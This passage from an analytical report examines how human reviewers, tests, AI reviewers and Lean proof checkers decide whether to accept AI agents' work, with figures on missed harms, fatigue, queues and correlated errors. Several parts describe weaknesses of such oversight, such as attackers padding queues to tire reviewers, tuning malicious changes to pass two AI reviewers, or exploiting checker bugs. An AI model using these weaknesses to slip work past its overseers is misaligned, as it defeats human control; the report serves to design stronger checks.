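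Reviews listed more issues when they started from GPT-4's review, an average of 11.8 compared with 7.7 without it, but the additions were mostly minor. Two outside developers rated severity from 1 to 3. They gave the planted problems an average of 2.2, the extra issues that people found 1.8 and GPT-4's extra issues 1.6. In one program, GPT-4 missed a serious bug that made the code convert hexadecimal numbers using base 8 instead of 16.

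The AI reviews did not save time either. The differences were not statistically significant, so the experiment doesn't establish that the reviews slowed people down. Even with the complete list, developers had to read each comment and check it against the code.

Tufano and colleagues recommend that people review the code before reading the AI's comments. This seems sensible for a project that uses both human and AI review, because a person who starts from the AI's comments is less likely to look where the AI found nothing. A current model would find more of the planted problems than GPT-4 did. But reviewers might also be more inclined to stop at its list, and a harmful line that the model missed would then be more likely to pass review.

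### When harmful cases are rare

The experiments all contain far more problems than an acceptor would normally see.

| Experiment | Share of cases with a planted problem | Share of those that got past people |
|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues | 50% | 24–55%, depending on the screen |
| Yan | 39% | 40–60%, depending on the group |
| Li and colleagues | 100% | 75–91%, depending on the warning |
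| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues | 50% | 46% with either display |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | 67%, half of them hidden | 61% of the hidden ones |
| Tufano and colleagues | Every program | About half without an AI review |

Some of Dissanayake and colleagues' results suggest that expecting problems makes people better at finding them. After three tasks, participants learned how their code had performed. They had fixed 27.8% of the hidden defects in those tasks, and they fixed 51.4% in the second half. One participant had begun to suspect "a trap in the questions". Practice may account for some of the gain.

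Reviewers may stay alert only briefly after seeing code fail. Participants fixed a hidden defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came straight after code that had visibly failed, but in only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, and the researchers call it suggestive. If one good result is enough to make people relax, a maintainer who has just merged 200 harmless changes could miss far more than the participants did.

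Other differences could have the opposite effect. Nobody in Yan's experiment risked their own money or bank records, and one programmer in Dissanayake and colleagues' study reported putting in less effort because the tasks felt unimportant. A maintainer who will have to repair the damage has more reason to be careful. The experiments can't show which influence is stronger.

The false refusal rates may not carry over to ordinary work either. People who expect trouble are likely to refuse more harmless requests, so the 14.2% of legitimate requests refused on the best screen in the invoice study could overstate the rate in ordinary work.

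The ranking of the four screens is perhaps more likely to hold than the percentages, but it depends on people continuing to read the extra information. Someone who has approved hundreds of harmless requests may stop, and the advantage of that information would disappear. For this reason, Hossain and colleagues recommend varying the share of harmful requests in future studies.

These experiments also did not measure approval fatigue over a full working day, as most took an hour or less. An organisation could measure it by occasionally adding safe imitations of harmful requests to its own approval queue and counting how many staff approve. The test requests would have to look like real attacks, or staff would only learn to recognise the tests.

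## Checks made by machine: tests, AI reviewers and proof checkers

Software can check the thousandth submission the same way as the first, without the carelessness a human reviewer can develop after hundreds of harmless requests. But it can only partly determine whether an acceptor should let the work take effect.

Suppose the agent's leap-year fix for the date library treats every fourth year as a leap year. Tests for 2024 and 2028 would pass, but 2100 is not a leap year, so the library would print wrong dates from March of that year. An AI reviewer might point this out without being asked about 2100, or might miss it. A proof checker could rule out the mistake for every year at once, because no valid proof exists that this code follows the calendar. But a proof about dates would not show whether the code also sends a password to a stranger.

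### Code that passes its tests

A test runs code on chosen inputs and compares the results with ones specified in advance. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects, uses only tests to judge an agent's work. A fix must pass both the tests for the reported problem and those for the rest of the software.

In a study published in March 2026, four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 fixes by AI agents much as they would review real pull requests. They also reviewed 47 fixes that people had written and the projects had merged. The maintainers did not know which fixes came from an AI.

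The maintainers accepted 68% of the human fixes, so their standard varied considerably. The researchers adjusted for this by scoring agents relative to that figure, so an agent with 34% of its fixes accepted would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have refused about half of the agents' fixes that passed the tests. They refused some for style or project conventions, which the tests did not cover. They refused others because the fix broke other code or did not solve the problem, which the tests had missed.

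The agents had one attempt each and could not respond to comments, so many of the refused fixes may have needed only another round of work. The agents also used models from 2024 and 2025. Newer models are much stronger, but their work can still fall short of what an employer would accept. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met Epoch AI's standard for an employee.

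### Tests that refuse good code

Tests also reject some correct code. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 benchmark problems that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious flaws in the tests or the description for 82 of the problems (59.4%).

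In 49 of the 82, the tests required the fix to be written in a particular way. For example, the tests for a tool that draws diagrams of code required a function called "get_annotation", which the problem description never mentioned. A correct fix that used another name would fail. In another 26, the tests checked for things the description did not specify. One description covered a single fault in a mathematical function, but its tests came from a pull request that had fixed three.

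These flaws remained after a screening in which three experts reviewed every problem. In another analysis, OpenAI points out that developers write the tests in a pull request to check one specific change, so those tests can be too strict and reject a different solution that is also correct.

The maintainer study found far fewer false rejections. Its maintainers reviewed 31 fixes that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and found only one problem where the tests had rejected a valid fix. This is compatible with OpenAI's result because OpenAI chose problems that a strong model often failed, where flawed tests are likely to be common, and counted tests that could reject a correct fix, whether or not they had done so. If none of the other 362 problems had flaws, the share of flawed problems in the whole benchmark would be about 16%.

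In a real project, a lenient test usually does more harm than an overly strict one, because it can pass bad code without warning anyone. When an overly strict test fails, the contributor sees the failure and can rename the function or ask the maintainer to correct the test.

### Grading for the merge

Cognition, which makes Devin, has tried to measure the maintainer's decision more directly. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) presents the company's benchmark as the first to grade whether a maintainer would merge a change. *FrontierCode 2.0* (Cognition, 2026) describes the current version. More than 20 open-source developers each spent over 40 hours per task, using projects they maintain.

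A solution that fails any "blocking" criterion scores zero, and the remaining criteria determine the scores of the other solutions. Some criteria test whether the agent understood more than the request stated. For example, if the request describes a bug in one part of the code and a neighbouring part has the same bug, a thorough agent fixes both. An ordinary test for the reported bug would pass even if the agent fixed only that one.

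In October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5%, GPT-6 Astra 42.8%, Grok 4.7 28.6% and Gemini 4 Argon 26.3%. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 49.1% for Fable 5.2. If every attempt counts equally, at least 49.1% of Fable 5.2's solutions must have met the blocking criteria, because no solution can score more than 100%. The true share is probably higher, since some of those solutions presumably lost marks elsewhere. The score doesn't mean that maintainers would merge 49.1% of the model's changes.

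This method is useful for comparing models, but maintainers can't use it to check each pull request because a project could not spend 40 hours writing criteria for every one. In 80% of the tasks, Cognition's reference solution differs from the change the project had merged, and closer review often found subtle cases that the merged change had missed.

### AI reviewers

An AI agent made one of those discoveries, a security flaw in a project's own code, and Cognition told the maintainers after a person had confirmed it. A test would have caught the flaw only if someone had already thought of it. An AI reviewer doesn't need a list of right answers written in advance, and AI reviewers already take part in about a third of the agents' pull requests in AIDev.

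AI reviewers can find faults even in software that experts examine closely. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) describes a bug that the security company Trail of Bits found with GPT-5.6 in Lean, a language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check. The bug was in a function that extracts part of a text. Ilunga used it to make Lean display its marks of approval beside a nonsensical proof of Fermat’s Last Theorem.

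Successes like these don't show how many faults the reviewer missed or how often it flagged sound code. curl's results with Anthropic's scanner give a rough idea of the false alarm rate. Of the 45 vulnerabilities the scanner reported, 9% were false alarms if any real bug counts as a valid finding, and 89% were if only bugs that endanger users count. A project has to choose between these standards before it lets an AI reviewer block a release.

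Missed faults are harder to count, because someone has to know already where they are. Researchers could repeat the 2024 experiment with planted problems to find out how many a current model misses, and include sound code to measure false alarms.

An agent's code and its review may also share a mistake if both come from the same model. A model that treats every fourth year as a leap year could write faulty date code and then approve it. Using a reviewer model from another company should help, but perhaps less than expected. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce specific details of problems or fixes from SWE-bench Verified, which suggests that their training material overlapped. Models that learned from the same code may have picked up some of the same errors. A direct test would give several models code with the same planted faults and check whether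 models from one family miss the same ones unusually often.

Submitters can also deliberately mislead AI reviewers, which is a good reason to limit GitHub's option for AI approvals to files where a bad change would do little damage.

### The small program behind a Lean proof

Proof checkers have a much narrower task than AI reviewers, but they settle almost completely whether a proof's steps follow logically. In Lean, an author writes a theorem's statement and then a proof, often using commands that fill in routine steps. Lean expands these into a detailed record in which each step applies a basic rule of logic. A small program called the kernel checks the record and rejects the proof if any step doesn't follow.

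Breitner (2026) explains in *Riemann con leche* that every Lean proof has to pass the kernel, a small program that checks it. The person or AI that wrote the proof can therefore be unreliable, and so can most of Lean, because the kernel should reject the record that a mistake produces. Anyone deciding whether to accept the proof has to trust the kernel instead of millions of lines of argument.

That program can have bugs too. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known unsolved problem about sequences of whole numbers. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) reports that the kernel accepted it because it failed to check part of an unusual kind of definition. An independent checker called nanoda accepted it as well, because the version used had a different bug that also let the proof through. Lean's developers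 pushed a fix for the kernel bug within an hour of receiving a report.

Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) reports no known case in which an independent checker caught a false proof that a kernel had accepted, and compares the practice to towing a spare car that also breaks down. De Moura, who created Lean, replies that it took two separate bugs to let this proof through. The developers of nanoda, an independent checker, had already fixed their bug, so an up-to-date copy would presumably have rejected the proof. An extra checker helps much less if it inherits the first one's mistakes, as a third checker, lean4lean, did when it copied the part of the kernel's design that contained the bug.

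Lean has since added stronger protection with con-leche, a checker that comes with a proof of its own reliability (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). The proof assumes that standard set theory is consistent, and it doesn't cover bugs in the software that turns con-leche into a running program. Con-ron, a second version written in another programming language, reduces the risk from such bugs.

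### The Riemann hypothesis, certified in a day

A difficult case for these checkers came on 20 November 2026, when the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026), he found it with Claude, the AI made by his employer, Anthropic. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, which would take a referee 197 days to read at one line a second without stopping.

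Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct the next day, on four grounds:

1. The formal statement of the hypothesis is right. It was already in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, and experts had examined it.
2. The code compiles, as dozens of people confirmed on their own machines.
3. The code proves that statement and not a similar one. Volunteers put the statement in a separate file, and two independent tools compared it with Alpöge's theorem.
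4. Each step of the proof is valid, according to Lean's kernel and several independent checkers.

Sutherland (2026) reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that nanoda took about 28 minutes to check the proof on 80 processor threads, and con-leche just over three minutes on 64. Sutherland also confirmed that the proof assumes only Lean's three standard axioms. Without that check, a proof could assume the result it was supposed to establish.

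Claude also wrote con-leche, under Breitner's close supervision, so its acceptance of the proof was less independent than it might seem. But nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote in a different language, accepted the proof too. It also doesn't need the faulty text function that Ilunga described, which was in the version of Lean that the proof used.

The checkers read an exported record of the proof instead of running Alpöge's code, so harmful code in the original files could not interfere with them. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* recommends this kind of caution for any AI-generated proof that nobody has reviewed, and groups such proofs with deliberate attempts to deceive. Breitner has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being told to, but the extra checks take little effort.

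### The part that people still have to read

A proof checker can confirm that a theorem follows, but not that its formal statement matches what the author meant. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, the claim that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. The Lean version is false because it covers all "natural numbers", which in Lean include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

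That mistake would be noticed quickly, because nobody can prove a false statement. A statement that is true but too easy is more dangerous. If the author had accidentally restricted n to 4, a case that Fermat proved, Lean would accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem.

In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many with Lean code. Xena reports that for about 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code proves a smaller result from the same paper. OpenAI never said that the code covered every main theorem, but a reader who saw only "checked in Lean" could easily assume it did.

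Some statements are too long to check at a glance. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite symmetries. To understand what it proved, a reader has to read about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library. Xena had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully.

The Riemann hypothesis was much easier in this respect. It states that every zero of the zeta function, apart from the known ones at −2, −4, −6 and so on, has real part ½, and this takes only a few lines to write on top of Mathlib's definitions. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had given a formal statement in a refereed journal more than a year before the proof appeared. The mathematicians who had to accept the proof therefore had their own definition of success,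 which Alpöge could not adjust to suit his argument. Maintainers are often in a weaker position, because the agent that writes a fix may also write its tests.

An AI may also change the argument of a written proof while translating it into Lean. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) found that OpenAI's Lean proof about the equations of fluid flow does not correspond to the written one. This doesn't undermine what the Lean code proves, but it means a journal can't treat the code as a check on the text it is about to print.

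Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity in written mathematics. Their result concerns the hardest possible cases, so it doesn't show that translation usually fails. It is still a reason to have a human make the final comparison.

### Whether a correct proof is enough

Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* in September 2026. They accepted that AI can solve major problems, but argued that a solution is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding. They also argued that AI companies harm mathematics by treating famous problems as benchmarks.

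The Riemann proof illustrates their point, since nobody can learn much by reading 17 million lines. The Lean and Mathlib communities ended their certification by saying they look forward to work that explains the proof's ideas. The proof is already useful, though, because many earlier theorems were proved by assuming the Riemann hypothesis, and mathematicians can now use them without that condition.

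In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (2026), Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues are generally optimistic about AI but warn that a careless rush to put mathematics into Lean would probably do "lasting damage". Unchecked definitions could cause such damage, because a mistake in one affects every theorem that uses it.

Software maintainers have a similar reason to want more than correctness. They will have to change the code later, and every change is slower and riskier if nobody understands the code. A journal editor can also reasonably ask for an explanation that readers can follow, even if the theorem is beyond doubt.

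### Which decisions a machine could settle

A decision suits a proof checker if the acceptor can write down, before seeing the submission, a precise rule that covers what matters. Access control comes close to meeting this condition. The Lean website describes how Amazon's cloud business proves security properties of Cedar, a language for rules about who may do what in a computer system. The proofs concern a model of Cedar, so Amazon also runs ordinary tests to compare the model with the software its customers use.

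The agents' performance fixes would be another candidate, because a fix that only makes software faster should leave its results unchanged. Requiring a proof that the old and new versions give the same results on all inputs within normal use would have exposed the ten merged fixes that broke this rule. Such proofs would take a lot of work for most existing software, though, and the requirement would also block a fix that happened to correct an old mistake.

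Most acceptance decisions contain one part that a machine could check and another that it couldn't:

| Decision | What a machine could check | What needs judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Merge a performance fix | The results stay the same | Whether the extra speed justifies more complicated code |
| Grant access to a file | The request follows the access rules | Whether the rules give access to the right people |
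| Pay for concert tickets | The price and the seller match the user's conditions | Whether the seats are close enough to the stage |
| Rely on a court filing | The cited cases exist and contain the quoted words | Whether they support the argument |
| Issue an acne prescription | The treatment is on the approved list | Whether the AI has recognised the condition correctly |
| Publish a theorem | The formal proof is valid | Whether the statement is the intended one and the ideas are worth reading |

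An acceptor can move some decisions from the last column to the middle one by making the rule more specific. But a ticket buyer who listed the acceptable rows would lose an excellent seat in a row they hadn't thought to list. For prescriptions, nobody can write a complete rule for what every skin condition looks like in a photograph, so a physician has to judge the difficult cases.

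## What calculation adds about rare harms, queues and layered checks

Harmful requests were far more common in the experiments with human reviewers than they probably are in ordinary work. Arithmetic can extend the results to rarer harms and longer queues, provided the assumptions are stated.

### One right refusal in 190

Suppose reviewers receive 10,000 requests from agents, 10 of them harmful. Suppose also that they use the best of the four screens that Hossain and colleagues tested and err as often as the study's participants did, approving 24.2% of harmful requests and refusing 14.2% of legitimate ones.

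| | Refused | Approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 7.6 | 2.4 | 10 |
| Legitimate | 1,415 | 8,575 | 9,990 |

Only 7.6 of about 1,423 refusals are right, or roughly one in 190, compared with 91 of 108 in the experiment. The error rates are the same in both, and only the mix of requests has changed. The share of refusals that are right is h(1 − m) / [h(1 − m) + (1 − h)f], where h is the share of requests that are harmful, m is the false acceptance rate and f is the false refusal rate. In this batch, f would have to fall to about one in 1,300 for half the refusals to be right.

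The check can be worthwhile even if few of its refusals are right. If each wrong refusal wastes five minutes of somebody's time, 1,415 of them waste 118 hours. Reviewing 10,000 requests at the study's median of 33.2 seconds takes another 92 hours. Together, that is about 28 hours of work for each harmful request stopped, which is justified if the request would have leaked a customer database but not if it would have bought $12 of travel insurance.

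The conference papers that Sakai and colleagues checked for invented references show a similar pattern in real data. Their software flagged 15% of the papers that had no confirmed invented reference, close to the reviewers' 14.2%. About one flag in ten was correct, because 1.7% of the papers had a confirmed invented reference. If only one paper in 1,000 had one, about one in 150 of the same software's flags would be correct.

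### Why people miss more when harm is rare

The calculation assumes that reviewers still catch three quarters of harmful requests when these fall from half of all requests to one in 1,000. Research on visual search suggests they would catch a smaller share. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* cites the original experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, in which people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did.

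Experts also miss more when what they are looking for is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 100 old mammograms, half of them showing cancer, into the normal work of 14 radiologists over nine months. This raised the share of cases with cancer only from about 0.3% to 1%. The radiologists missed 30% of the planted cancers. Later, six of them read the same 100 mammograms in one session and missed 12% of the cancers. All six found seven of the 15 cancers the group had missed in the clinic.

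The second reading took place in a laboratory, so rarity was not the only difference. But the radiologists knew that no patient depended on that reading, and if that had any effect, it should have made them less careful.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much more willing to answer "absent", while their ability to tell targets from other things did not reliably change. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, which may reflect publication bias, so the true shift may be smaller. The shift was also larger when people learned after every answer whether they had been right. People deciding whether to accept AI output seldom get such quick feedback, which may protect them somewhat.

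The calculation can include this shift by raising the suspicion score at which reviewers refuse a request, while leaving the overlap between the scores of harmful and legitimate requests unchanged. If both sets of scores follow bell curves of equal width, the error rates in the approval study imply that the centres of the curves are 1.77 standard deviations apart. If reviewers who rarely see harm raised their threshold until they refused only 1% of legitimate requests, they would approve 71% of harmful ones.

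In the batch of 10,000, about seven harmful requests would pass instead of 2.4, and wrong refusals would drop from 1,415 to about 100. One refusal in 35 would be correct. A manager who looked only at complaints about wrong refusals would think the reviewers had improved.

Lapses of attention may also matter. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 people with targets in either 10% or 50% of trials and attributed most misses of rare targets to mind wandering. If they are right, shorter sessions could help more than another warning.

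Most of this research uses pictures, and reading code or an approval prompt is a different task. The study closest to an acceptance check is *You shall not pass*, in which people compared faces with photo IDs. They made more errors on whichever was rarer, matches or mismatches, even when it made up 20% of the total.

The effect is hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues, including slower responses and two people searching together. Only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, and they also increased false alarms. An organisation that plants imitation attacks among its approval requests might therefore improve its reviewers' detection as well as measure it, but it should expect more wrong refusals. In the mammogram study, no radiologist reported recognising an inserted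 case, which suggests that planting can work unnoticed.

### A queue close to capacity

Reviewers also need time, and delays grow much faster than the workload. Assume one reviewer who can finish an average of μ submissions a day, while λ arrive each day at random moments. In the standard model, review times also vary randomly, following an exponential distribution. The mean time from arrival to decision is then 1/(μ − λ) days. For a reviewer who can finish 10 a day:

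| Arrivals per day | Mean time to a decision | Average number waiting or under review |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.2 days | 1 |
| 8 | 0.5 days | 4 |
| 9 | 1 day | 9 |
| 9.5 | 2 days | 19 |
| 10 or more | No stable average | Keeps growing |

Raising arrivals from 8 to 9.5 a day adds 19% to the work and quadruples the delay. The reviewer is still idle 5% of the time at 9.5, but submissions arrive in clumps, and the reviewer can't use idle time on Monday to read what arrives on Tuesday. At 12 arrivals a day, the backlog grows by two a day, or 60 in a month.

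The formula supports modest admission limits for a project near its capacity. A limit that reduces 9.5 submissions a day to 8 cuts the delay by three quarters. Such a limit would not be enough for a project that receives twice what it can read. curl seems to have been in that position for several days in October 2026. At the project's earlier minimum of 1.5 person-hours per report, ten reports a day needed at least 15 person-hours from its small team.

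A company's records show what can happen instead of an endless queue. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied 196,212 pull requests at a software company whose technology chief had asked engineers to double their output with AI. The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew 1.5 times. Applying the published shares to those totals gives a rough picture for every 100 early pull requests:

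| Human review | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| With a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approval without comment | 50 | 146 |
| None | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

Reviews with comments grew about as fast as the number of reviewers, and the median reviewer still wrote about three a month, which is consistent with a fixed capacity for careful review. The extra pull requests mostly received approval without comments or no human review, while the share with an AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. Total time from first commit to merge or closure increased, but the queue did not grow without limit, because the company stopped sending every pull request through the same check.

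The queueing formula does not account for this because it takes review time as given. An overloaded acceptor can keep the queue short by reading less, so a short queue is weak evidence that review is working well. At this company, the share of pull requests that reversed earlier changes did not rise, which is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. But changes are reversed only after someone notices a fault, and these submissions came from colleagues, so there was little reason to expect an attack.

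### A reviewer who tires

Escalation means sending an action to a person instead of letting software allow it. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) models what happens if each escalation leaves the reviewer less attention for later ones. A guard program gives each of an agent's actions a risk score from 0 to 100 and escalates those at or above a threshold.

The reviewer in the model catches every dangerous action during the first C reviews. After that, the reviewer's reliability, meaning the chance of catching a dangerous action, falls by two percentage points with each review until it reaches 20%. Reliability at review ℓ is r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C)). With C = 25, it is 60% at the 45th review and 20% from the 65th onward.

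Turan applied this formula to 125 actions and tried different thresholds.

| Reviews before fatigue (C) | Safest share to escalate | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Let through if the guard escalates everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Escalating every action lets more harm through because reviewing harmless actions leaves the reviewer less attention for dangerous ones. Escalating too few also lets harm through, because the guard then allows dangerous actions itself.

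An attacker could exploit the same decline. Suppose the guard escalates 88% of routine actions and an attacker sends 50 harmless ones before a malicious one. The reviewer sees 44 harmless requests first, so the malicious one is the 45th and has a 40% chance of approval. If the guard escalated only 26%, the reviewer would still be fresh after those 50 actions, and the attacker would need to send about 100 before the chance of approval began to rise.

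These results come from a model run on scored data, and Turan did not observe any human reviewers. The conclusion that full escalation is worse depends on the shape of the decline, which Turan assumed. The formula also leaves out rest and recovery. Turan labeled 83 of the 125 actions as dangerous enough to need approval or blocking, so harmful actions were common in this data rather than rare. The labels are also uncertain because one person assigned them, and three AI-simulated reviewers agreed only moderately on which actions were risky.

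Real reviewers differ from the model even before they tire. A fresh reviewer in the model would approve none of the overreach, but Yan's most careful group approved two fifths of it. The groups with fewer prompts approved a larger share of what they saw, contrary to the model's prediction. This is a weak test of fatigue, however, because the sessions were short and the groups saw different selections of prompts.

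The company record fits the model better, since comments became rarer as each reviewer's load doubled. But lack of time would produce the same pattern even without fatigue. A study that followed real reviewers through a full day, with harmful requests planted at different points, could distinguish fatigue from lack of time.

### Two checks that make the same mistakes

A second check is an obvious remedy for a reviewer who misses things, but its value depends on whether it misses different things. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the exact formula. If two checks miss shares p₁ and p₂ of harmful submissions, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, they both miss

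p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)].

If two checks each miss 20% of bad outputs and their misses are independent, both miss 4%. A correlation of 0.5 between their misses adds 0.5 × 20% × 80% = 8%, so both miss 12%. With a correlation of 1, they miss the same 20%, and the second check catches nothing new.

Gorbett and colleagues measured such correlations by having 15 AI models judge true and false statements. When they used a simple classifier to read each model's judgement from its internal activity, the average correlation was 0.36 between models from the same family and 0.26 between models from different families. If each model had a 20% miss rate, using models from different families would reduce joint misses from 9.8% to 8.2%. Halving each model's miss rate to 10% within the same family would reduce them to 4.2%.

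The measured results also suggest that accuracy matters more than variety. In same-family pairs, both models accepted 9.8% of false statements, compared with 8.9% in mixed pairs. With another kind of classifier, mixed pairs did slightly worse, at 8.9% compared with 8.4% for same-family pairs. An acceptor choosing a second AI reviewer should probably prioritize its accuracy over who made it.

Evidence from defect-finding is less direct. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) reports a 52.2% overlap between the findings of two reviews by the same model, and 37–46% between reviews by different models. A different model adds more new findings, but overlap in reported findings doesn't measure how often both reviewers miss the same defect.

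Better models may also make more similar errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more correlated among more accurate models and among models from the same developer, and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that similarity rose with capability. Greater accuracy can still reduce joint misses. If two models' miss rates each fell from 20% to 10% while the correlation between their misses rose from 0.36 to 0.6, the share of cases that both miss would fall from 9.8% to 6.4%.

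An attacker can make the checks' failures much more correlated than any average from ordinary errors would suggest. Someone who can test a malicious change against both AI reviewers will submit the version that passes both. Checks that use different evidence, such as reading the discussion and running the code in the myNetwork case, are harder to defeat together.

Extra checks also refuse more good work if any one of them can block a submission. Two independent reviewers who each refuse 14.2% of legitimate requests would together refuse 26.3%, or about 2,630 in the batch of 10,000. A second check also helps only the submissions that receive it, and only 12% of the 33,596 agent pull requests that Duma and colleagues examined had recorded reviews by both a person and an AI.

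Putting an automatic filter before a person makes the remaining harm rarer, so the person may catch a smaller share of it. The filter can still be worthwhile, because if it removes nine of the ten harmful requests, at most one can pass even if the person misses it, compared with 2.4 under the original assumptions. But the organisation may mistakenly keep counting the person as a strong second check when that person now sees almost only harmless requests.

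### Checking at the receiving end

Computer scientists faced a similar choice about where to put checks long before AI agents existed. *End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (Saltzer, Reed and Clark, 1984) considers copying a file from one computer to another. The disk may misread it, software may garble it, the network may lose part of it, or either computer may crash.

They recommend checking the finished copy. The receiving computer reads the file back from its own disk and calculates a checksum, a short number that depends on the file's contents. If this doesn't match the original's checksum, the transfer starts again. The comparison catches damage from any step, including steps nobody suspected. Checks along the way can reduce the number of repeated transfers, but they can't replace the final check.

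A network at M.I.T. checked data each time it travelled between two gateways, so programmers assumed the whole transfer was reliable. But the data was not checked while it sat in a gateway's memory, and one gateway was swapping a pair of bytes there about once in every million. The swaps corrupted source files of an operating system, and the files' owners had to compare them by hand with old printed listings.

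For AI agents, a producer's misuse filter resembles an intermediate check, and a maintainer's decision resembles the final check. In the myNetwork case, the final check worked even with the filters off. RubyDoc made the same mistake as the M.I.T. programmers when it ran whatever RubyGems had published, as if publication proved it was safe.

Earlier checks are still useful because they save work. If a network loses one message in 100, a file of 100 messages arrives complete 37% of the time, and one of 500 messages less than 1% of the time. Resending the whole file after each failure would soon become impractical. Similarly, a producer's filter can keep an acceptor's queue below the point where delays rise sharply.

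The argument works less well when the receiver has nothing to compare the result with. A file has a checksum and a purchase may have a price limit, but a maintainer has no such number for whether code does what the project needs. The programmers who missed hidden defects in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues were also checking at the receiving end. Retrying also cannot undo some harms, such as a leaked password.

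Sometimes the necessary evidence is available only before the point of acceptance. In the invoice example, a monitor beside the agent could follow the file's history, but the auditor receiving the file could not. Moors stresses trust as a criterion for where a function belongs in *A critical review of “End-to-end arguments in system design”*. An acceptor who trusts the monitor's operator can reasonably use the monitor's record, but a maintainer can't reasonably rely on an unknown agent's account of its own history.

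Saltzer and colleagues call their argument a guideline and warn that identifying the "ends" takes care. For a package, the end could be the registry, the documentation service or the programmer who installs it. The package takes effect differently at each, so each needs a check suited to the harm the package could do there.

### Checking every access

Nine years earlier, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* had set out the principle of complete mediation: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." The rule covers start-up, recovery and maintenance as well as normal use, and it requires a reliable way to identify who is making each request. Under the same principle, any shortcut that reuses an earlier approval should be treated with suspicion, because the requester's authority may have changed since.

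This suits questions that software can answer exactly and with little computation, such as whether an account may merge code or a payment is within its limit. Blanket approval relies on a remembered decision, whereas GitHub's option to cancel an approval when code changes reflects the same caution about such decisions.

Checking permissions solves only part of the problem. In the invoice example, every permission was in order, so checking them at each step would have let the file through. Likewise, GitHub can verify that a developer has authority to merge an agent's pull requests, even if nobody has read them.

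Saltzer and Schroeder also recommend that important actions require two keys, held by different people or programs, so that one deception is not enough to authorize them. This fails if one agent controls both keys, or if the second person approves whatever the first one did. In either case, the correlation in the layers formula is close to 1.

Complete mediation covers every route to the data, so it also applies to break-ins like those at Hugging Face and the Medicare portal, which a merge or payment rule does not. In practice, though, designers overlook some of the routes.

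The rule is impractical if "checked" means read by a person. At 33.2 seconds each, 10,000 requests would take one reviewer more than two working weeks. Queues would be long, and perhaps ten of the requests would be harmful. Saltzer and Schroeder's own list includes ease of use, so that people apply protection routinely and correctly. Software can check the authority behind all 10,000 requests and leave people to judge far fewer, chosen by how much harm each could do and whether anyone could undo it.
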